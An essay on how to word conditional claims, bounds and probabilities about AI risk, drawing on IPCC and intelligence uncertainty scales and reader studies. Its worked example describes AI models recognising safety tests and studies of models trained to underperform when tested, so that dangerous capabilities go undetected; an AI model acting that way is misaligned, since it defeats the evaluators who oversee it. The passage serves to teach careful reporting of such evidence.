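# How to state conditional claims, bounds and probabilities about AI risk so that they are read as meant

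## Conditional claims, bounds and probabilities, and how each is misread

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence does serious harm, from fraud and accidents up to the loss of human control or human extinction. Much of this harm lies in the future, so people who write about it predict what will happen, say what would happen if some condition held, put upper or lower bounds on quantities, and estimate how probable outcomes are. These statements look similar on the page, and readers, journalists and critics often read any of them as a confident prediction. Climate scientists, epidemiologists, demographers and weather forecasters have the same problem and have studied it for longer, so most of the evidence comes from their fields.

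### The kinds of claim

The examples below are invented and all concern one imaginary worry, that AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) will steal from banks.

- A *prediction* is a statement of what will in fact happen, with no condition attached. "By the end of 2029 an AI agent will have stolen more than $100 million from a bank."
- A *conditional claim* is a statement of what happens, or how probable it is, if a stated condition holds. "If banks let agents approve transfers without human review, the probability of such a theft by the end of 2029 is 50%."
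- A *projection* is a model's output given stated assumptions, which the modeller need not expect to hold. "With agents handling 30% of transfers and security unchanged, the model gives 1,000 thefts of all sizes in 2029."
- A *scenario* is a described course of events, one of many possible, which its author writes for people to examine and does not necessarily expect. "In March 2028 a bank drops human review to cut costs. In May one of its agents finds a way around the transfer limit."
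- A *lower bound* is a value that a quantity or probability does not fall below, and an *upper bound* is one that it does not exceed. On a quantity: "Agents stole at least $40 million last year", from an author who counted only the thefts that banks reported. On a probability: "The chance of a $100 million theft by the end of 2029 is at least 5%."
- A *probability estimate* is the author's best single figure. "The probability of such a theft by the end of 2029 is 11%." If the figure takes in every way the theft could come about, whether or not any particular condition holds, it is an *unconditional probability*.

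Official usage roughly matches this list, though it is not uniform. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts" (*AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary of its sixth synthesis report). Epidemiologists may define these terms differently. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey of epidemic models, treats projections as forecasts made for several scenarios, and predictions as forecasts for the most likely scenario.

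Even some specialists don't keep to their own field's definitions. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed climate scientists in 2008, and Bray put the same questions again in 2013. *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (Bray 2013) reports that about 28% of the later respondents used "projection" for a probable development, which the IPCC calls a prediction, and about 16% used "prediction" for a merely possible one. The 2008 figures were 29% and 20%. Among scientists with five years' experience or less, roughly 35% thought that a model run from a scenario yields a prediction, compared with 15% of those with more than fifteen years. Since climate scientists mix up the words this often, the label "projection" will probably do little to help a lay reader of a text on AI, so the sentence itself has to state the assumptions.

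### From a conditional to an unconditional probability

Call the condition X (banks drop human review) and the outcome Y (a theft of more than $100 million by the end of 2029). The law of total probability connects the two kinds of figure:

P(Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) + P(Y|not X) P(not X)

P(Y|X) is the probability of the theft if banks drop review, and P(Y|not X) is its probability if they keep it. Suppose the author thinks banks have a 20% chance of dropping review, and that the theft has a 50% chance of happening if they do and a 1% chance if they do not. Then P(Y) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.1 + 0.008 = 0.108. So when this author writes "50% if banks drop review", the unconditional probability they assign to the theft is 10.8%.

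Readers cannot work out the unconditional probability from the conditional one alone. With the 50% and the 1% unchanged, P(Y) is 45.1% if the chance of dropping review is 90%, and just under 2% if that chance is 2%. A reader who knows the 50% and that P(X) is 20% can work out only that P(Y) lies between 10% and 90%, because P(Y) also depends on how likely Y is if banks keep review. An author who wants readers to know the unconditional probability has to state it or give all three inputs.

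### The usual misreadings

Readers of a conditional claim tend to drop the condition. In the bank example, they take the author to mean "a 50% chance of a huge theft", nearly five times what the author believes. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on population forecasting, wrote that users treat demographers' projections as forecasts. In the comments under Bray's post, the climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. complained that researchers make the same mistake in papers on climate impacts, often writing "will" where the model runs support only "could". The public quarrel over Imperial College London's 2020 epidemic projections, which included a projection of deaths if nobody acted, came largely from the same mistake.

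Readers mistake a bound for the best estimate, so that "at least 5%" becomes "5%". Some indirect evidence comes from a weather forecast experiment described in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021). Savelli and Joslyn showed people a forecast temperature with a bracket around it, marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the real temperature. A key explained each number, but 36% of participants still took the top of the bracket for the forecast daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. The error was about as common when the researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the graphic. When they gave the same information as text, 94% identified the right numbers. I would not apply the 36% figure to a sentence about AI, because weather websites often show a daily high and low and participants may have expected to see them.

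An author who widens a range to be safe may sound ignorant. In five experiments reported in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed 923 people forecasts from rival teams of scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and the other 2.2 to 5.4 °C. The first range contains the second, so it is at least as likely to be right. Yet only about 40% chose the wide range when asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, and people mostly chose the narrow one when asked which conveyed more certainty.

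Some readers round a probability to yes or no. Konold (1989) interviewed 16 undergraduates for *Informal conceptions of probability* and found that some of them treated a question about probability as a request to predict what would happen this time, then judged the answer right or wrong afterwards. Such a reader takes "11%" to mean "no theft" and, if the theft happens, concludes that the estimate was wrong. The sample is too small to show how common this reasoning is. Other readers mistake the probability for an amount. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites a survey in which most German respondents took a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

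Finally, readers mistake a scenario for what its author expects to happen. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts that the writers of a set of IPCC emissions scenarios published in 2000 were pressed to attach probabilities or name a "most likely" scenario. They refused because they thought any such figure would mislead. Their reasons were respectable, but without stated probabilities, readers are left to supply their own. A single detailed narrative such as AI 2027, a 2025 account of how superhuman AI might arrive, is even easier to mistake for a forecast.

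### Misreading, disagreement and poor statement

Many hostile replies come from people who understood the claim. A restatement test, which asks readers to say what a text claims in their own words and numbers, distinguishes most of these replies from misreadings. Someone who answers "It says 50% if banks drop review, but I'd say 5%" has understood the claim and disagrees with it.

The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a conditional claim. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) disagree with the claim as stated: they keep the "if" and object that the book does not supply the evidence for it. A critic who objects that extinction is not inevitable has either dropped the condition or is addressing P(X), the probability that anyone builds it.

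A wrong restatement may be the fault of the reader or the author. The book's full condition, as given in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics: if someone builds it, will we all die*, covers an artificial superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". The cover omits this qualification, so someone who has seen only the cover and reports that any superintelligence would kill everyone, however it was built, has read the cover correctly.

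Testing a second wording on similar readers is a better way to find out whether the format or the reader caused a misreading than arguing about what a careful reader would have noticed. In Savelli and Joslyn's work, the error rate for the same forecast fell from 36% with the bracket to about 6% with text. The graphic therefore caused most of the errors, and an author who gets results like these should change the format before blaming readers.

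### Whether a projection is a prediction under another name

Some critics reject the distinctions altogether, and they are partly right. Briggs (2014), in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, argues that all three are equivalent when people use them to look ahead, and that all carry the same burden of verification. Every forecast depends on a model and on some guess about conditions, however trivial. For example, a modeller might use a climate model that is sensitive to the price of oil to make a forecast for the case where the price stays above some level. If the price then falls below that level, the modeller calls the forecast a projection, and nobody checks it. But the same model also implies a forecast for the low price. Briggs wants someone to compute that forecast afterwards and compare it with what happened, because otherwise people could defend a bad model indefinitely by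 saying that its forecast was only a scenario.

Ahlburg and Lutz reach a similar conclusion from how demographers choose which projections to publish. They note that a projection is correct by definition unless somebody has made an arithmetical or similar error. But demographers publish only a few of the many projections they could compute, and they surely pick the central one because they think it is the most likely. It is also reasonable for readers to treat the high and low variants as the limits of what is probable.

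Von Storch defended the IPCC's usage in the discussion under Bray's post. He wrote that a projection describes a possible outcome and a prediction describes a probable one, and that terminology cannot be false because it is a matter of agreement. He seems right about the words, but this does not answer the charge of evasion.

The argument from selection proves less than Ahlburg and Lutz want it to. Authors may publish a scenario for reasons other than thinking it likely, such as to describe a worst case, compare two policies, or get people to prevent it. The baseline scenarios in the IPCC (2014) glossary, for example, assume no climate policy beyond what governments have already adopted or planned, and serve as "counterfactual constructions" against which to measure further policy. The argument still holds against an author who offers one "central" case without giving a reason for the choice.

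Briggs's demand for verification deserves a fuller answer, and Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, supply most of one. They start from an airline that projects its earnings for a 2% and a 5% rise in travel and then sees a rise of 3%. Comparing either projection with the actual earnings mixes two errors. One is *scenario deviation*, which arises because the world did not follow the assumptions. The other is *model miscalibration*, the error that would remain if it had. The gap between projection and observation is the sum of the two:

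projected − observed = (projected − what would have happened under the assumptions) + (what would have happened under the assumptions − observed)

A model's error can cancel out the effect of a condition not being met. Suppose the bank model predicts 1,000 thefts if agents handle 30% of transfers, when that share would really lead to 750. If agents instead handle 40%, and the extra transfers add 250 thefts, the total is 1,000. The model then looks accurate, even though its prediction for a 30% share was 250 too high.

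Nobody can observe the 750, so it has to be estimated. Howerton and Lessler tried three methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, with projections for vaccination rates of 30% and 50%. Scoring only the scenario nearest to reality gave systematically biased results. The other two methods did better. One reran each model with the actual vaccination rate, then fitted how its error varied with that rate. The other used the differences between places to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50%. Howerton and Lessler want authors to choose measurable conditions and to write the evaluation plan when they design the scenarios, before anyone knows which choice would make the model look better.

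Real projections have been tested this way, though by the first and weakest method. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 published rounds of projections, each with four scenarios. In seven rounds, a virus variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks in. The researchers excluded the weeks after that point and, for the rest, scored the scenarios closest to what had happened. The combined model's 95% ranges contained the real number of cases only 79% of the time. For the typical individual model, the figure was 40%. Failed assumptions can fairly be blamed for some of the misses, but the models were also overconfident when their assumptions roughly held.

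Each kind of claim can meet the burden of verification if its author states enough at the start:

| Kind of claim | What the author must state | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | The outcome, the date, and how to settle whether it happened | The date passes without the outcome |
| Probability estimate | The same, plus the number | Over many estimates, outcomes that occur much more or less often than the numbers imply; a single outcome refutes only 0% or 100% |
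| Conditional claim | A condition that anyone can check, its deadline, and the outcome or probability that goes with it | The same as for a prediction or an estimate, but only in cases where the condition held |
| Projection | The value of every assumption, including those held fixed, and a model that others can rerun | A large error after a rerun with the real values |
| Scenario | Its purpose, whether the author expects it, and which parts the author asserts | The failure of an asserted part, or a step that could not happen |
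| Bound on a quantity | The quantity, the period, and how sure the author is | A sound measurement on the wrong side; a value far above a lower bound is no error |
| Bound on a probability | The event, the period, and the grounds for the bound | A long run of comparable cases with a frequency on the wrong side |

This helps less with the largest AI risks. The two better methods in Howerton and Lessler's simulation need many places where the condition took different values, but a claim about what happens once somebody builds a superintelligence concerns a single world. An author can still rerun the model with the actual conditions, as Briggs asks. But Howerton and Lessler show that two models with the same error under the actual conditions can have very different errors under the conditions originally assumed, so a good score on the rerun only weakly supports the original conditional claim.

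## Deciding what the evidence supports before choosing the words

Calling a large AI-run theft "likely" gives it a probability and implies that somebody has grounds for one. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's procedure for checking the grounds first. In the fourth assessment, each of the IPCC's three working groups could choose its own way of expressing uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter of a book about the panel. The note gave all three the same method, which was also used in the sixth assessment.

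The method separates confidence from likelihood. *Confidence* is a judgement of how good the evidence for a finding is and how much experts agree on it. *Likelihood* is the probability of an outcome. Someone tossing a fair coin can be very confident that the probability of heads is 50%, while someone who puts the probability of an AI-caused banking crisis at 2% may have almost no evidence for that figure.

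### From the evidence to the form of the claim

Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way usually count as robust, but ten papers that all analyse the same dataset would not.

They derive a level of confidence from these two ratings: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula for this. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but two teams of authors could assign different levels to the same combination. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors state a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of the ratings is at the top, they do so when they can, and otherwise report the ratings, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". If the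 evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings. They should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting such a finding.

A probability comes last, and only if statistics, a model, a survey of experts or some other quantitative analysis can supply one. Authors can then give the number or use a term from the likelihood scale. The middle term, "about as likely as not", means a probability of 33–66%. The other six form pairs, one for high probabilities and one for low:

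| High term | Probability | Matching low term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "very likely" and "likely". The boundaries are meant to be fuzzy, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a numerical range such as 90–95% where the information allows it. Readers often interpret the terms differently from the official ranges, which is another reason to print numbers. An important restriction for AI is that authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea.

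How specific a claim can be depends on what the authors know about the quantity. The note has six criteria for this, A to F. The invented examples below are again about AI agents that steal from banks.

| Criterion | What the authors know | What they state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or they understand the processes poorly or cannot measure them | Evidence and agreement, with no confidence level; if the change could go either way, the conditions for each | "Agents could raise thefts by opening new routes or lower them by catching fraud (limited evidence, low agreement)." |
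| B | The direction, but not the size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement; why they do not expect the opposite | "Letting agents approve transfers raises losses (medium confidence)." |
| C | The order of magnitude | As for B, plus the assumptions, and confidence in any assumption that matters a lot | "Losses would be tens of millions of dollars a year (medium confidence), if security stays as it is (low confidence)." |
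| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence; what determines the ends of the range | "Losses in 2029 would be $20–90 million (medium confidence)." |
| E | The probability of an event or a range | The probability or likelihood term, and any assumptions | "A theft of more than $100 million by the end of 2029 is unlikely (11%)." |
| F | A full distribution | A graph or percentiles, with numbers for the tails where possible | "Median loss $40 million; a 5% chance of more than $300 million." |

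Under criteria E and F of the IPCC note, authors should give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high, and they then need not mention confidence. A probability given alone by an IPCC author therefore implies good evidence. Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe would probably not meet this standard, since nobody has a record of comparable cases to check them against. Some critics conclude that such numbers are too unreliable to use at all, but an author who gives no probability can still make the other kinds of statement the note allows.

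Mastrandrea and colleagues add that when one finding depends on another, authors should evaluate and report the certainty of each separately. They think this is especially appropriate when an outcome would be grave and is highly certain if the condition holds, even if the condition itself is doubtful. Many claims about advanced AI are of this kind, and a single confidence label on the whole sentence makes them ambiguous. "If banks drop human review, an agent will steal more than $100 million (low confidence)" could come from an author who doubts that banks will drop review, or from one who doubts that the theft would follow.

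With the earlier figures of 20% for banks dropping human review and 50% for the theft if they do, an author using the scale's terms would write, "Banks are unlikely to drop human review. If they do, a theft of more than $100 million by the end of 2029 is about as likely as not." This wording makes clear which half is doubtful, but it loses information. From the terms alone, a reader can work out only that the probability of both events is between 0 and about 22% (0.33 × 0.66), while the author's figure is 10%. The numbers should therefore appear beside the words whenever a reader may want to combine the two halves.

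Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and people anchor on earlier figures. They also recommend that the chapter include a *traceable account*, which describes the evidence, the agreement and any assumptions behind each key finding.

They also encourage authors to describe the improbable but severe outcomes in the tails of a distribution, with numbers if possible and in words if not. The fourth assessment left out the rapid flow of polar ice, though it noted the omission. This matters because, as *Uncertainty* points out, a levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise is very different from one built for the top.

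Authors can state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, but people disagree about when it is. When governments reviewed the 2021 report line by line, the German delegation asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The authors replied that natural variability could mask the warming for a while.

### A worked claim about safety tests

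According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose three authors want to make this claim, and their first draft reads: "AI models will hide dangerous capabilities from safety tests." The evidence in the rest of this example is invented.

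The draft combines two findings: models recognise tests more often than they used to, and a test works less well on a model that recognises it. The authors assess the two findings separately.

They find five studies of recognition, by separate groups, that measured how often a model remarked in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. Models from a year ago did so in 15–30% of tests, and the newest in 45–80%. All five studies show a rise and no specialist disputes it, so the evidence is robust and agreement is high. They have a range (criterion D), but each group picked tests to suit its own purposes, and nobody can calculate the chance that the next model will fall between 45% and 80%. They therefore give the range with high confidence and no probability.

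For missed capabilities, they find two laboratory studies. In each, researchers trained a model to do badly whenever it recognised a test, and the test then missed a capability the model had. Nobody has caught a released model doing this, and specialists disagree about whether the laboratory result carries over. They therefore rate the evidence as limited and the agreement as low. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, since recognising a test can hardly make a capability easier to find, but its size is unknown (criterion B). Because both ratings are so low, the authors report only the ratings.

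Before they met, each author had also written down a probability that testing would miss a dangerous capability in a model that recognised the test. They wrote 5%, 30% and 70%. The average is 35%, which the scale would turn into "about as likely as not". But a spread that wide means that they do not know, and the note rules out the phrase for that purpose. Had the most senior author opened the meeting with 30%, the others might have moved towards it, and "about 30%" might have gone into the report with nothing behind it. The finished statement reads:

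> The newest AI models recognise 45–80% of safety tests, up from 15–30% for models a year ago (high confidence). If a model recognises a test, the test is worse at detecting a dangerous capability (limited evidence, low agreement), but we cannot say how much worse. In the worst case, a developer would release a model with an undetected ability to help someone kill large numbers of people. No study has measured how often tests miss such an ability.

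The record that goes with it:

> On whether models recognise tests, five independent studies point in the same direction, and we know of no dissent. The range describes models already tested and is not a forecast. We give no likelihood term because the groups chose their tests differently. We assume that a model that mentions a test has recognised it; the true rates would be higher if models also recognise tests without mentioning them. On missed capabilities, we have two studies of specially trained models and none of released models. Both studies and general reasoning support the same direction, but the size of the effect is unknown. Our individual estimates before discussion were 5%, 30% and 70%, and we did not average them. Good studies of released models would let us assign a confidence level.

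### How the guidance fares in use

IPCC authors apply the note unevenly. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of experts who were contributing to the sixth assessment cycle. Thirteen of the 16 physical scientists who answered (81%) said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists, life scientists and engineers. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Authors writing about how companies and governments will handle AI face the same difficulty.

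For *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), Janzwood examined the language of three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people involved in such reports. Some chapter teams had written their text first and added the uncertainty terms once they had a better idea of which findings would go into the summary. But the judgement of how certain a finding is should shape the claim itself. Teams also used some terms by accident. One chapter of the report on land describes changes in crop choice that "will likely be necessary", apparently without intending a probability.

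Low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries for policymakers. Space there is limited, and one author said that governments could rightly ask why they were being told about findings in which scientists had low confidence. The same habit would do more damage in writing about AI risk, where the evidence is often thinnest for the worst outcomes, because it would remove those outcomes from the only pages most people read.

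The most persistent criticism is that confidence and likelihood are hard to tell apart. Most of Janzwood's interviewees distinguished them, treating likelihood as the result of a particular model or statistical analysis and confidence as the scientist's judgement of whether to believe that result. But one said that in practice "very confident" and "very likely" express similar levels of trust. So when the IPCC writes that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" decreased in every month of the year, a reader cannot be sure whether "very likely" is a calculated result or the scientists' own judgement.

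Some critics object to the distinction. If probability is a degree of belief, as Bayesians hold, then confidence in a finding is already a probability, and it makes little sense to forbid people to read it as one. One answer, which Janzwood takes from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, is that confidence describes how resilient a probability is. This is worth telling readers, whatever it is called, because further evidence won't change the 50% for the coin, while one good study might raise the 2% for the banking crisis to 20%.

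Kause and colleagues measured some of the blurring by asking their experts what range of probabilities best fitted "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with either high or medium confidence. For "likely", 50% of the answers fell inside the official range with high confidence, but only 18% did with medium confidence. The figures for "very unlikely" were 42% and 20%. The test was strict, since an answer of 60–80% for "likely" counted as wrong. Still, medium confidence made the experts' ranges wider and closer to 50%, although the note gives each term the same range whatever the confidence.

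Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets analytic standards for US intelligence, bars analysts from putting a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC often does this. Kause and colleagues quote a finding from one of its reports that a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century is "very unlikely", with "high confidence" in brackets at the end. An intelligence analyst would need two sentences, one for the probability and one for the confidence. The survey supports the worry behind the rule but does not show that splitting the sentence helps, because nobody tested that version. Still, authors writing about AI should probably split such sentences, since doing so adds only a few words and leaves room to give the reason for the level of confidence.

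Writers who use words like "likely" should name the scale that defines them. In ICD 203, the standard for US intelligence analysis, "likely" means 55–80%, while in the IPCC's scale it means 66–100%. A 60% chance is therefore "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale.

Janzwood describes two more radical fixes. One would replace the confidence scale with a five-level rating of scientific understanding. The other would attach confidence to the width of a range, so that an author might have high confidence in 5–40% but low confidence in 15–20%. The second suits AI risk well because it lets an author give a number without claiming precision. But Løhre and colleagues found that readers tend to take a wide range as a sign of ignorance.

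Opponents can also exploit calibrated language. According to *Uncertainty*, the Saudi Arabian delegation at the 2021 meeting repeatedly objected to wording that was not on the official scales, such as "dominant", which slowed the proceedings and raised doubts about findings that were hard to quantify. Another criticism in the chapter is that a finding that does not fit the scales, such as one from a small anthropological study, rarely counts as "key".

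Despite this, the IPCC appears to have kept the note for its seventh assessment. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops in February 2026, still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. Work on the assessment has continued since then, with expert review of Working Group I's first draft scheduled for 10 August to 2 October 2026.

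The guidance may yet get a supplement. The briefing, which the IPCC has not endorsed, describes a framework called GRADE as complementary. Its users check a body of evidence for bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and selective publication. Indirectness would have been the main problem in the worked example, where the studies concerned specially trained models. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, the 2010 note's first author, argue that applying the present guidance often yields confidence statements that rest on expert judgement and that others could not replicate. They want systematic reviews to supply the basis for such statements, at least for evidence about policies already tried.

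### Calibrated language in AI assessments

AI assessments have nothing as developed. Bengio and colleagues begin their report by describing its scope, independence and review process, but they give no scale for confidence or likelihood there. The summaries that follow use "likely" and "plausible" in their everyday senses. For instance, Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

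That sentence comes close to meeting criterion A. It presents the future pace of progress as unknown and gives a possible cause for a change in each direction: shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. But it does not rate the evidence for each, so a reader cannot tell whether acceleration is meant as a serious possibility or mentioned only for completeness. Elsewhere the 2026 edition tries to be more specific, with scenarios and forecasts that draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

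In July 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This statement is about the evidence and would be true whether the probability of catastrophe were 0.1% or 60%, but people who want a prediction will take it as one. Adding "and we cannot yet give a probability" would make that mistake less likely.

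AI developers use their own terms for risk. In a 2025 report, Anthropic considered the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it very low but not completely negligible. On the IPCC's scales, "very low" is a level of confidence, so a climate scientist could take it to mean that the evidence is poor. Readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether Anthropic means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

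*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024), a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, recommends that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms for probability ranges, especially in public documents. Egg Syntax argues that most laypeople who disagree with the field are confused in good faith, and that the IPCC's terms have already been through thirty years of controversy. Egg Syntax accepts that numbers are often better than words, and asks only that people who do use words use them consistently.

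The post itself raises the main objection, that estimates of AI risk can be more extreme than the scale allows for. "Virtually certain" covers everything from 99% to 100%, with no separate term for 99.99%. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1% and one in a million, a ten-thousandfold difference that matters a great deal if the outcome is human extinction. Egg Syntax replies that such extreme estimates probably need numbers anyway, which seems right.

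More seriously, the proposal covers only the likelihood terms. An author could adopt them, write "unlikely" based on a hunch, and sound as rigorous as a climate scientist with forty years of measurements. For AI risk, the ratings of evidence and agreement and criteria A to F are more useful to borrow, because few claims have a probability that would satisfy criterion E.

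## Expressing a probability in words, in numbers or in both

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

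The misunderstanding within the board is the more worrying one, because its members had worked on the text together and believed they agreed. A group that settles on "a real risk of catastrophe" after a long argument about AI may also disagree without knowing it. Its members can find out in a minute by each writing down a number.

Other readers of intelligence also disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant. In a survey reported in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts most often read it as 60% and policy staff as 70%, but only about half of each group came within ten percentage points of its most common answer.

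Kent and a colleague responded with a table that tied five terms to odds. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They had begun with eleven terms, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They also reserved "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and ruled out putting an adjective in front of it, as in "serious possibility". Kent gave up on getting the table printed in every estimate, but the IPCC and US intelligence now use similar scales.

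### What readers take the words to mean

The largest open dataset on how people interpret probability phrases comes from an online quiz, described in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Over 5,000 people made more than 150,000 judgements, giving a percentage for each phrase and choosing which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability. They split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. "Realistic possibility" had the highest variance of any phrase, but British intelligence uses it as an official term for a 40–50% chance. It meant 25–50% on an older British scale, listed in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015).

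Knowing the audience would not help a writer much in predicting how a phrase will be read. Kucharski found only small differences between groups, such as American estimates about 1.03 times as high as British ones. Most of the disagreement about a phrase is between people of the same age, country and education. The respondents had chosen to take a quiz about probability words, so the general public may vary even more.

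*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the phrases in sentences, rather than on their own as the quiz did. At the University of Illinois, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values it could have. One group had no guidance, a second could open the IPCC's table of terms by pressing a button, and the other two saw a numerical range beside each term.

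Among participants who saw no numbers in the sentence, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, just short of the IPCC's 90–100%, but a quarter put it below 70%. Readings at the low end were further off. The median was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although "very unlikely" is supposed to mean 10% or less. The wording of the sentences may explain some of this. To get enough examples, the researchers had reversed the wording of some "likely" statements, so that one said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who loses track of the two negatives will give a high number.

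Larger surveys found the same pull towards 50%. In a nationally representative American survey that Budescu's group published in 2012, the average reading of "likely" was 54% and that of "unlikely" was 44%, only ten points apart although the words are supposed to be opposites. The group then repeated the survey in 24 countries and 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readings in every sample were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public took "very likely" to mean 62% on average.

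The pull varies in strength. In an experiment with sentences from US intelligence reports, described below, readers took "likely" to mean 73% on average and "unlikely" to mean 29%. An author therefore cannot correct for the pull by choosing a stronger word than they mean. Writing "very likely" for a 70% chance would lead some readers to the right number but mislead those who interpret the phrase using the author's scale.

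### Numbers beside the words

The IPCC's remedy is to print its table of terms in each report, but readers rarely look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers in the 24-country study opened the table about one time in eight, and then tests whether a more convenient design would do better.

In one study, 924 people, most of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. The sentences used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", which have fixed probability ranges in Intelligence Community Directive 203. One group saw only the words. A second also had a link to the full table of ranges, and a third could hover over the phrase to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

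The main measure was how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. Only about half the people who had the link or the hover text ever used it, despite instructions. Those who did still averaged only 44% with the link and 49% with the hover text, so looking up a definition once or twice is evidently not enough for people to remember it.

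Several of the experiments also recorded how often a reader's best estimate fell inside the official range:

| Experiment | Scale | Word only | Word, table available | Word with range beside it | Range only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US survey, 2012 | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% | not tested |
| 24 countries, 2014 | IPCC | not tested | 27% | 40% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues | US intelligence | 59% | 64% | 82% | not tested |
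| North American experiment, 2021 | NATO | not tested | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The rows differ partly because their scales and samples differ. The US intelligence range for "likely" is closer to ordinary usage than the IPCC's, and Wintle and colleagues drew their participants from people who had already asked to hear about a research project. Comparisons within a row are fairer, and in every row, putting a range beside the word works best.

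The gain is largest for the strongest terms. In the 24-country study, the share of correct readings rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Writers on AI risk also need these terms most, since many of their claims concern outcomes they consider improbable.

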